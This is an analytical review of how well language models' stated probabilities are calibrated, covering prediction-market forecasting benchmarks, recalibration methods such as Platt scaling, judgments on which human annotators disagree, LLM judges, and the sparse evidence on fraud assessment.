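Many recent tests take their questions from prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event occurs. A contract trading at 80 cents implies a probability of about 80 percent, so researchers can compare the model's forecast with a human one.

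### Keeping the outcome out of the test

The safest test is a live one, in which models make their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which takes 20 new events a day from prediction markets and records the models' probabilities before the events resolve. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced another live test, which draws its questions from markets, forecasting platforms and regularly updated data series.

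Live tests are slow, so many researchers instead use past questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tests five models on KalshiBench, using only questions that closed after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models.

A cutoff date keeps the outcome from the model only if the model can't search the web, because a later article may reveal it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, warns that search engines can misdate pages and that telling a model to ignore what it knows works badly. It questions several claims that models match the best human forecasters, because those claims rely on tests of this kind.

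### How many forecasts it takes

A gap between stated probabilities and outcomes can easily be due to chance. For example, *Winning by Peeking* (2026) sorted 178 resolved Polymarket contracts into ten bins by price. The largest gap was in the 20 to 30 percent bin, where prices implied that 25 percent of the events would happen and 12 percent did. But the bin held only 33 contracts, so the standard error was 7.5 points and the gap was 1.7 standard errors, which is not unusual for the largest of ten gaps.

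The standard error of an observed frequency is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For events with a true probability $p$ of 90 percent, it is 5 percentage points when $n$, the number of forecasts, is 36, and 2 points when $n$ is 225. But few forecasts are that confident. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a probability of 90 percent or more to only 20 of the 300 events in KalshiBench. At that rate, a researcher would need about 3,400 questions to collect 225 such forecasts.

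Small samples also inflate ECE, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to it in either direction. With 300 questions spread over ten bins, as Claude's were, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06. ForecastBench deals with small samples by waiting before ranking a model, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) found that a reliable ranking takes about 50 days of predictions.

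### Chatbots and people

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave chatbots and people the same forecasting tasks. In one study, they predicted the winners of American football (NFL) games using the teams' records. In another, on the day before the 2024 Academy Awards, they predicted the winners of nine awards, each with five nominees. In a third, they guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted, which isn't forecasting but tests the same kind of self-assessment. After each task, the chatbots and people estimated how many of their answers were right.

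| Task | Forecaster | Sample | Actually right | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL games | People | 502 people | 60.6% | 58.7% |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 9 weekly runs | 66.4% | 67.1% |
| | Bard | 10 weekly runs | 56.7% | 65.7% |
| Academy Awards | People | 106 people | 3.65 of 9 | 4.29 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 15 runs | 5.20 of 9 | 5.83 |
| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 15 runs | 6.13 of 9 | 6.13 |
| Sketches | People | 164 people | 12.38 of 20 | 12.87 |
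| | ChatGPT-4 | 30 runs | 12.50 of 20 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30 runs | 0.93 of 20 | 14.40 |

The chatbots were far more overconfident about the sketches than about the forecasts. Before the main round of sketches, Gemini predicted it would get about 10 right. It got fewer than one right, then estimated that it had gotten more than 14. ChatGPT's estimate also rose, from 13.23 to 16.07, while people lowered theirs slightly, bringing them closer to their actual scores. The university's press release, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel), presents overconfidence as the general result, which fits the sketches much better than the football or awards forecasts.

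Gemini's perfect average on the awards is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 15 runs predicted the same nine awards and one surprise winner could have changed every run. Each forecaster also rated every prediction separately. Gemini's ratings had an AUROC of 0.58 (95 percent interval 0.48 to 0.68), so they may have been no better than chance at separating its right picks from its wrong ones. ChatGPT's ratings had an AUROC of 0.75 on the awards but 0.55 on football.

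### Single models without search

The models in those studies date from 2023 and 2024. KalshiBench tested newer models on 300 questions about sports, politics, entertainment and other subjects. Of these questions, 40 percent resolved "yes". The models received only the question and the rules for resolving it, without news or market prices.

Nel reports an expected calibration error of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.284 and 0.395 for the other four models. GPT-5.2 did worst. Of the 104 events to which it assigned a confidence of 90 or more, only 34 percent happened. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

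These figures are probably wrong for every model except Claude. The prompt asked for an answer of yes or no, followed by the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that gave an event a 5 percent chance should have written "no, 5". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but wrote a number below 50 only once. It had evidently stated its confidence in its own answer, so "no, 95" meant the event almost certainly wouldn't happen, but the scoring treated it as a 95 percent forecast that it would. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi seem to have done the same on many questions.

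Nel's analysis of overconfidence avoids most of this problem because its averages count both a 5 and a 95 as 95 percent confidence in the answer given. The table below shows those figures alongside the mismatch between answers and numbers.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Mean confidence in answer | Answers right | Right when confidence was above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 79% |
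| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 85% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 68% |

All five models were still overconfident, by 4 to 16 points overall and by more at their highest confidence levels. GPT-5.2 was right about 72 percent of the time when its stated confidence was above 90 percent, which is poor but well above 34 percent. DeepSeek's better figure is based on fewer than 50 answers. Without GPT-5.2's misread numbers, little evidence remains that reasoning harms calibration.

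Claude mostly followed the instruction, so its original figures are usable. It gave 20 events a probability of 90 percent or more, with an average of 95 percent, and 14 of them happened. A calibrated forecaster would almost never do that badly by chance. But the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent, so these 20 events are too few to justify adjusting Claude's numbers. Claude was also overconfident about events it considered unlikely. It gave 36 events a probability of less than 10 percent, which implied that about 2 would happen, and 7 did.

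Better calibration alone would have improved Claude's forecasts only modestly. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which collects probabilities for 3,000 Polymarket questions from models without search, uses a version of the Brier score's decomposition that splits the refinement loss in two:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the calibration loss. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the Brier score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall share of events that happened. Claude's binned results on KalshiBench give a reliability of 0.020, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.241. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty equals its Brier score of 0.227. Replacing each of Claude's stated probabilities with the frequency of events in its bin would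 lower the score to 0.207. Most of the remaining score comes from uncertainty that Claude could not resolve from the questions alone.

Nel compares this score with the 0.15 to 0.20 typical of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Those scores come from other questions, which may have been easier or harder, so they don't show how people would have done on KalshiBench.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast questions that the Metaculus community had also forecast, and all three were considerably less accurate. Events they put at about 50 percent usually happened less than half the time. Claude's calibration curve spiked at 50 to 60 percent, but that bin held only three questions. All three events happened, which would occur about one time in six if each had exactly a 55 percent chance.

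The wording of the request can also turn overconfidence into underconfidence. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found GPT-4.1 close to calibrated for forecasts up to about 70 percent and overconfident above that. When asked for the forecast as part of a fictional story, two Claude Sonnet models assigned a probability of about 50 percent to events that happened 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 was the closest to calibrated when asked directly, but not when asked for a story.

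### Models that see news and market prices

Prophet Arena gives every model the same package of recent news and current market prices, so it tests how well a model turns evidence into a probability. Yang and colleagues evaluated 23 models on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. They excluded forecasts made within three hours of the outcome, when access to breaking news matters more than judgment.

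| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

GPT-5's lead over the market is well within the margin of error, about 0.006 for each. The expected calibration errors (ECEs) are much lower than on KalshiBench. Of the 23 models, o3 was the best calibrated, and its forecasts below 10 percent and above 90 percent were almost always correct. A single model's high stated probabilities can therefore be trustworthy under some conditions.

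On a sample of 100 events, the models' Brier scores were best when they had both news and prices and worst when they had neither. A model that sees the price can start from a forecast that many traders have already refined. It can't simply be repeating the price, because then its ECE would equal the market's, but these results don't show how well calibrated it would be without the price. Sports made up 76 percent of the events. The events contained 72,136 yes/no questions, but many were linked, since only one team can win a championship, so they provide less evidence about calibration than the same number of independent questions would.

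### A system's probability and a model's number

A forecasting system uses one or more models as part of a longer process. It may search the web repeatedly, collect several forecasts, combine them, and correct the result using past outcomes. The final probability can be much better than any probability a model stated during the process.

Averaging helps even if the individual forecasts don't improve. For $k$ forecasts $p_i$ with average $\bar p$, and an outcome $y$ of 1 or 0,

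$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (p_i-y)^2 = (\bar p-y)^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the average Brier score of the separate forecasts, and the first term on the right is the Brier score of their average. Suppose three runs give an event probabilities of 95, 80 and 50 percent, and it happens. Their separate scores average 0.0975, while their average forecast of 75 percent scores 0.0625. The difference comes entirely from the disagreement among the runs. Averaging does not make any individual run better calibrated.

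Many systems finish with Platt scaling, which adjusts a probability $p$ to

$$\hat p = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. With $b = 0$, an $a$ of 0.5 lowers 95 percent to 81, while an $a$ of $\sqrt3$ raises 80 percent to 92. Developers normally choose $a$ and $b$ to fit forecasts whose outcomes they know. Metaculus improved the average Brier score of its tournament bots on yes/no questions by 0.016 in this way.

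A correction fitted to one kind of question may be wrong for another. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. Its developers therefore also tried a separate adjustment for each source. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a fixed $a$ of $\sqrt3$, based on earlier findings that models' forecasts are too close to 50 percent. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

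A correction fitted to the right kind of question can greatly improve a model's stated probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to models judging scientific evidence. For four models without special training, Brier scores fell by between 0.077 and 0.102, while AUROC hardly changed. Their raw probabilities were badly scaled and would have misled anyone who used them about how likely each claim was.

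*AI forecasting in 2026* describes a case in which recalibration decided whether a system beat human forecasters. On 177 past Metaculus questions, the system's raw Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling improved the system's score to 0.0934, which put it ahead, but nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. The result did not hold up in a later informal test on other questions.

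The strongest recent claims also concern systems built around language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several entries were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for current information and combines several models. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, but the difference was not statistically significant.

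In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters in that comparison made their predictions once, in 2024, on different questions from those the newer systems answered. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans a new round of human forecasts in autumn 2026.

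The systems' forecasts on market questions also depend heavily on the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed 527 ForecastBench entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price they could have copied. None beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which run without search or other additions, provide the clearest test. Their median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The scale is 100 × (1 − √(adjusted Brier score)), so these results correspond to adjusted Brier scores of about 0.235, 0.102 and 0.085.

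Metaculus compares teams of bots with teams of professional forecasters on live questions. The professionals scored higher in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the differences could have been due to chance. They scored higher again in the January to April 2026 tournament (*FutureEval Spring Results*). In a survey of the autumn 2025 tournament, 38 percent of the winning bot builders limited their bots' probabilities to a set minimum and maximum. Those who did tended to score higher, probably because bots sometimes mistake an open question for a resolved one and submit a near-certain forecast.

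These rankings measure overall accuracy, so a high rank does not establish that events given a 95 percent chance happen 95 percent of the time. An agent that reads a firm's accounts and writes "95 percent" lacks the system's later steps unless someone adds them.

### Questions written to resolve

Forecasting tests need questions with a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome, so that the answers can be scored. Nel removed contracts with ambiguous resolution criteria. A suspicion of fraud has no such deadline and may never be settled. It also concerns a past event that the people responsible have tried to hide, whereas forecasting questions concern future events, such as next week's game, whose outcomes usually nobody is hiding.

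Forecasting whether a firm will be charged with fraud is different from judging whether it committed fraud. The question "Will regulators charge this firm with fraud by the end of next year?" has a clear resolution, but a dishonest firm may escape notice and an honest one may face charges that later fail. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) quotes a similar ForecastBench question, about whether people would widely attribute a costly infrastructure disaster to an AI cyberattack. That question can resolve "yes" even if the attribution is mistaken. A model could be perfectly calibrated about charges and attributions but badly calibrated about what the firm's directors did, because its forecasts would reflect how often investigators look and what they can prove.

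## Judgments on which people disagree

Researchers can check whether a message is polite, hateful or threatening only against other people's judgments, and people disagree. No later event settles the question, whereas researchers can score a forecast once its deadline passes.

Suppose 60 of 100 qualified readers call a message a threat, and a model answers "threat, 95 percent". Whether the model is overconfident depends on what researchers score its confidence against. The table shows the results for 100 messages that each split readers 60 to 40, for this model and for one that always answers "threat, 60 percent".

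| Scored against | "Threat, 95 percent" | "Threat, 60 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's verdict | Always right, underconfident by 5 points | Always right, underconfident by 40 points |
| One reader picked at random | Right 60% of the time, overconfident by 35 points | Calibrated |
| The full split on each message | 35 points too high every time | Exact |

A model gets the same result on the last two targets here only because every message has the same split. Suppose instead that 90 in 100 readers call half of the messages threats, and 30 in 100 call the other half threats. A model that always answers "threat, 60 percent" is still calibrated against a random reader, who agrees with it 60 percent of the time, but it is 30 points away from the true split on every message. Its average Brier score against random readers is 0.24, compared with 0.15 (lower is better) for a model that states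 the true split each time.

The majority label also depends on how many people vote. If 60 percent of all qualified readers would call a message a threat, a random panel of three will have a majority for "threat" about 65 percent of the time, and a panel of 25 about 85 percent of the time. Many datasets have three to five annotators per item, so the majority label on a contested item depends partly on which annotators happened to be chosen.

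The right target depends on the use. If one moderator will review the messages a model flags, the model's confidence should match how often a single moderator agrees. If a large panel will vote, the target should be the majority's verdict. Someone who wants to know which messages are contested needs the full split of moderators' judgments.

### The error that majority labels hide

Tao and colleagues argue that correcting a model's confidence with majority labels can make it worse at predicting what people will say. Their main example is temperature scaling, which fits a single temperature to labelled examples. If 60 percent of people call a message a threat and 40 percent don't, its majority label is "threat". The fit on such messages therefore improves as the model's probability of "threat" approaches 100 percent, even though only 60 percent of people chose that label. Only the model's mistakes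 on other messages limit how far the fitted temperature raises its confidence.

They first show this on artificial data with three groups of points, two on which annotators agree and one on which they split 70–30. Temperature scaling with majority labels lowered ECE against those labels from 0.033 to 0.011, but raised it against a randomly chosen annotator from 0.063 to 0.096.

They then ran tests on real annotations from two datasets. CIFAR-10H contains small, blurry photographs, each labelled by about 51 people. ChaosNLI contains 3,113 pairs of sentences, and 100 people judged whether the second sentence of each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives ECE against a randomly chosen annotator's label for two classifiers on each dataset.

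| Dataset and classifier | No correction | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to the full split | Fitted to one random label per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 0.278 | 0.106 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 0.360 | 0.116 | 0.035 | 0.032 |

Corrections fitted to majority labels reduced the error on ChaosNLI, where the uncorrected classifiers were extremely overconfident, but left an error of about 0.11. Fitting the same method to the full split of annotators' labels removed about 70 percent of that. More flexible corrections fitted to majority labels did no better, with errors of up to 0.131, so the 0.11 error came mostly from the labels.

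The last column matters most in practice. One label per item from a randomly chosen person worked as well as the full split, because individual labels average out over many items. Dataset makers can therefore support this kind of calibration by keeping one person's answer per item, not just the majority vote. If only majority labels survive, Tao and colleagues suggest assuming that people disagree about as much as the classifier's predictions are uncertain. This reduced the errors on ChaosNLI to 0.042 and 0.027, but the error of one skin-lesion classifier fell only from 0.170 to 0.155.

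The errors after fitting to majority labels were larger on two skin-disease datasets, between 0.17 and 0.25. However, the researchers simulated the annotators for these datasets from published rates of disagreement among dermatologists, so the size of those errors depends on the simulation. All these results come from the probabilities that small classifiers compute. The argument about labels also applies to a language model's stated confidence, but the errors may differ in size.

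### Whether models are less certain where people disagree

A model could do well on contested judgments if its uncertainty rose when readers disagreed. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested this on 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with one or more of 28 emotion categories. They asked four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to label each comment 40 times. Then they compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of the human labels, using entropy:

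$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in category $k$. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees. For two categories, a 95–5 split has an entropy of 0.29 and a 60–40 split has 0.97.

The correlation between human and model entropy was only 0.20 to 0.24. Three to five labels give only a crude measure of disagreement, which would limit the correlation even for a perfect model. But a small classifier trained on the same collection of comments, which may have included some of the test comments, reached 0.47, so the language models had room to improve. The models matched people best on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude and love, and worst on those that depend on context, such as approval and realization.

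This experiment measured the spread of repeated answers, which can differ from stated confidence, but its result fits the wider literature. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons found a partial match between models' answers and human disagreement, with differences between models.

Confidence that only weakly tracks human disagreement is a problem because models also do worse on items people disagree about. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. A language model judge scored 0.93 against the human labels where all five agreed, 0.80 where a majority agreed, and 0.755 where the most popular answer had only a plurality. A judge that was equally confident on every turn would be most overconfident on the turns where people disagreed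 most.

### Fourteen social-science scales

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) is the broadest test of stated confidence on such judgments. Social scientists increasingly use language models to turn text into numbers, for example by rating the politeness of thousands of emails. Wang, Deng and Yang collected nine datasets with human ratings of 14 qualities, including politeness, formality, offensiveness, hate speech, funniness, argument quality, three dimensions of emotion, and how much a statement on monetary policy favors higher interest rates.

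Eight models rated each text from 0 to 100 and stated the probability that their rating was within a certain distance of the true value (the paper's example is 10 points). A rating counted as right if it was within that distance of the human score. The table below gives averages over the 14 qualities, and its last column shows how closely the order of the texts by a model's ratings matched their order by human scores.

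| Model | ECE of stated confidence | Brier score | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.342 | 0.351 | 0.501 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.396 | 0.400 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.425 | 0.412 | 0.287 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.459 | 0.441 | 0.418 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.466 | 0.440 | 0.605 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.478 | 0.453 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.516 | 0.495 | 0.587 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.540 | 0.508 | 0.485 |

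These errors are very large. Every model's Brier score was worse than 0.25, which it would have got by always stating 50 percent. GPT-5-mini ranked the texts most accurately but was worse calibrated than GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company.

Most of the error is almost certainly overconfidence, although ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and a caption in the paper describes GPT-5-nano as underconfident about formality. GPT-5-mini's ECE on hate speech was 0.780. If that were underconfidence, the model's answers would have to be within the tolerance at least 78 percent of the time while its stated confidence was very low.

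The errors also varied widely between qualities. GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.077 on offensiveness, a tenth of its error on hate speech, although it ranked the texts about equally well on both (correlations of 0.670 and 0.627). The average error over 14 qualities is therefore a poor guide to the error on any one of them.

Agreement among repeated ratings, used as a measure of confidence, was worse calibrated than stated confidence for seven of the eight models, on a smaller sample of texts. For the four models with available token probabilities, the average probability of the tokens in the rating had a much lower ECE, between 0.180 and 0.228. But its Brier scores, between 0.229 and 0.262, were close to what a constant 50 percent would get, so these probabilities were less misleading but not very informative.

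### How much of the error comes from the scoring

A model's rating can fall outside the tolerance because the model misread the text, the tolerance is narrow, or the human score is imprecise. Some of the reported error therefore comes from how the researchers scored the answers.

The choice of tolerance strongly affects how well calibrated a model appears. Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini rate sentences from EmoBank, the source of three of the 14 qualities. On average, its ratings differed from the mean human rating by 0.512 on a five-point scale, or 12.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100. If its errors roughly follow a normal curve, about 47 percent of its ratings would be within 10 points of the human score and 79 percent within 20. If a model with these errors always stated 80 percent confidence, it would look overconfident by 33 points with a tolerance of 10 points and well calibrated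 with a tolerance of 20.

However, the question included the tolerance, as on LifeEval, so a calibrated model's confidence would have been 47 percent for a tolerance of 10 and 79 percent for a tolerance of 20.

Noise in the human scores seems to explain less. On EmoBank sentences with moderate agreement, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.7 on the five-point scale, or 7.5 to 17.5 points of 100. An average of five such ratings has a standard error of 3.4 to 7.8 points. Even a model that predicted exactly the average rating people in general would give would be within 10 points of the recorded average only 80 to 99.7 percent of the time. That could account for a calibration error of up to 0.20 on these sentences, while GPT-5-mini's ECE on the three emotional dimensions was between 0.316 and 0.668.

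The limits are much lower if the target is one new reader's rating instead of an average. The same perfect model would be within 10 points of that rating only 43 to 82 percent of the time, so a confidence of 90 percent would be too high on any of these sentences.

Models may also use a scale differently from the people who supplied the scores. After recalibration, which tends to give every answer nearly the same confidence, GPT-5-nano's Brier score on argument quality was 0.034. A constant confidence gets that score if about 3.5 percent of the ratings are right, meaning within 10 points of the human score. Ratings picked at random from 0 to 100 would be right at least 11 percent of the time. A model can do worse than that only if its ratings are consistently too high or too low. GPT-5-nano's positive correlation of 0.268 suggests that it may still recognize the better argument, even though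 it uses the scale differently.

So the 0.342 to 0.540 range overstates how badly the models misjudged the texts, though not how unreliable their stated confidence was as an answer to the question they were asked.

Wang, Deng and Yang removed most of the calibration error by fitting a correction to each quality. Platt scaling, for example, cut GPT-5-nano's average ECE from 0.403 to 0.023 over the nine datasets in this test. They object that it moves nearly all the confidences to the same value, and they prefer temperature scaling, which they say keeps more information. But in their own results, Platt scaling gave GPT-5-nano a better Brier score (0.161) than temperature scaling did (0.258). The confidences probably ended up so similar because the original ones contained little information.

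They also trained a small classifier on GPT-5-nano's ratings and confidences. The classifier's ECE averaged 0.228, compared with 0.403 for GPT-5-nano, but its Brier score of 0.248 was again about the same as that from always predicting 50 percent.

### Keeping only the confident judgments

Researchers who distrust some of a model's ratings may keep only those with high confidence. Wang, Deng and Yang show how this can go wrong, using about 4,000 sentences from minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. GPT-5-nano rated each sentence from 0 (favoring lower rates) to 100 (favoring higher rates). For each set of minutes, the researchers subtracted the number of sentences rated below 50 from the number rated above 50 and divided by the total. They estimated how strongly this score rose with changes in consumer prices.

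| Source of the ratings | Coefficient | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.0855 | 70% |
| GPT-5-nano, all sentences | 0.0477 | 64% |
| GPT-5-nano, confidence above 90 | 0.0261 | 40% |

The committee's language responded strongly to inflation when humans labeled it. When GPT-5-nano rated it instead, the measured response was little more than half as large. Keeping only the most confident ratings, as an economist might do to improve the data, nearly halved the response again and moved it further from the human result.

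The paper attributes the drop in the coefficient to miscalibration, but its comparison can't separate miscalibration from the selection of sentences. The human coefficient comes from all the sentences, including those the confidence filter removed. If confident ratings are concentrated on certain kinds of sentences, such as routine descriptions of the economy, even perfect labels for those sentences could give a smaller coefficient. Calculating the human coefficient on the filtered sentences would show how much of the drop comes from selection. The example still shows that a confidence filter can do harm, even with the best-calibrated of the eight models, but one regression on 37 documents doesn't show how often this happens.

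### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two responses from other models is better. People frequently disagree on such comparisons, and a judge that names only a winner doesn't show whether people split 90–10 or 55–45. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges to state the share of people who would prefer the second response.

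Their most successful method trained the judge by reinforcement learning, using a single vote per comparison. The reward is one minus the Brier penalty for the judge's stated probability, scored against that vote. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the average reward is highest when the stated probability matches the true share of voters. For a 60–40 split, the average reward is 0.76 for stating 60 percent and about 0.64 for stating 95 percent. The judge can therefore learn to state the split from only one vote per comparison. Damani and colleagues used the same penalty but scored confidence against correct answers instead of votes.

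The table compares the trained judges with the same models before training, and with temperature scaling of their token probabilities.

| Model and method | Mean squared distance from the split | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, stated after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-2-9B, reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stated after reasoning | 0.157 | 0.169 |
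| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature scaling | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 0.089 | 0.102 |

Training brought both models closer to the split. ECE improved for Qwen but not for Gemma, where temperature scaling did slightly better at much lower cost. The distance from the split is the better measure here, since the paper's calibration scores seem to use the majority vote as the right answer. (If they used individual votes, the Brier score would exceed the squared distance by about the same amount for every method, and it doesn't.)

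The training also made the judges more consistent, which matters because a verdict that depends on the order of the responses can't reflect the spread of opinion. When the researchers swapped the order and asked for a confidence without reasoning, Qwen chose the same winner 50 percent of the time before training and 90 percent afterward.

For the same total number of votes, one vote on each of 50,000 comparisons worked better than ten on each of 5,000, although the training methods also differed. This fits Tao and colleagues' finding that single labels are enough.

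The main weakness is that all the votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas. Inoshita and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such votes divide as human votes would. Li and colleagues also tested their judges on about 1,000 comparisons, each labelled by three human experts. The trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority of experts 73 percent of the time, and GPT-4 agreed 66 percent of the time. But Li and colleagues did not measure calibration on these labels, so whether the trained judges can state how real people divide remains untested.

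A model calibrated to human opinion can still make unfair judgments. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) gave six open-weight models sentences that could end in "him" or "her", such as one about a lawyer who had won a case. Human annotators decided which version reflected a gender stereotype, and a model's choice counted as right if it matched theirs. A perfectly calibrated model's confidence would therefore show how likely its choice was to match the stereotype the annotators had identified.

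The study used the token probabilities of the pronouns, not stated confidence. On one set of sentences, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.076 for GPT-J-6B, a model from 2021, to 0.327 for the much newer Gemma-2-9B. Calibration also differed between the pronouns. Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.106 overall, but 0.052 when it chose the male pronoun and 0.162 when it chose the female one.

The labels were majority votes, and the annotators agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.51 between pairs of annotators. If the two labels were equally common, two annotators would agree on about 75 percent of the sentences. A model with a perfect score from Sabir and colleagues could therefore still be overconfident about how another annotator would label a sentence.

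### One number or two

A single percentage can't show both how likely a model is to be wrong and how much people would disagree. Suppose a model is given the message "You know what happens on Friday" without the rest of the conversation. Every reader would call it a threat if the earlier messages were about a debt, and none would if they were about a party. The model assigns a 60 percent probability to a debt. For a second message, the model is given the whole conversation and correctly predicts that 60 percent of readers would call the message a threat and 40 percent would not. Its output should be "threat, 60 percent" in both cases, but reading the earlier messages would settle only the first, because readers of the second disagree even with the whole conversation.

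Let $s$ be the share of fully informed readers who would call a message a threat. The model doesn't know $s$, so it has a range of possible values in mind, with an average of $\mathbb{E}[s]$. The uncertainty about what one random reader will say then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[s]\,(1-\mathbb{E}[s]) = \mathbb{E}[s(1-s)] + \text{Var}(s)$$

The first term on the right is disagreement among readers, and the second is the model's uncertainty about what readers think. The total is 0.24 for both messages. For the first message, $s$ is either 0 or 1, so all of it comes from the model's uncertainty. For the second, $s$ is known to be 0.60, so all of it comes from disagreement among readers.

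A model could report the two parts by stating how likely a reader is to call the message a threat and how likely two readers are to agree. The first probability is 60 percent for both messages. The second is 100 percent for the message about Friday and 52 percent for the other (0.6² + 0.4²).

Checking these answers takes more data than most datasets provide. One random reader per message is enough to test the first, as in Tao and colleagues' experiments, but the second requires at least two independent readers per message. If the model instead gives a range for the share of readers, such as 50 to 70 percent, a small panel is too imprecise to check it well. For a 60–40 split, the standard error of the observed share is 22 percentage points with five readers and 5 points with 100.

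The readers also need to see more of the conversation than the model did. If they saw only the message about Friday, some would guess that it concerned a debt and others a party. Their labels would then differ because they lacked context, and this could be mistaken for a difference of opinion.

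## Judgments of fraud and other wrongdoing

Very few studies have tested whether a model's stated probability of fraud matches how often fraud is present. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a survey, finds that most of the evidence on fraud is about detection, with little from real deployments and especially little on calibration.

Researchers have mostly measured yes-or-no answers, warnings or risk scores rather than probabilities. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) had models judge, yes or no, whether a set of company accounts contained an error. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) measured how strongly models warned investors about dubious schemes. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2025) asked models to rate the risk of financial transactions from 1 to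 5. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) had models state their confidence when sorting money-laundering alerts, but did not report how that confidence compared with the outcomes.

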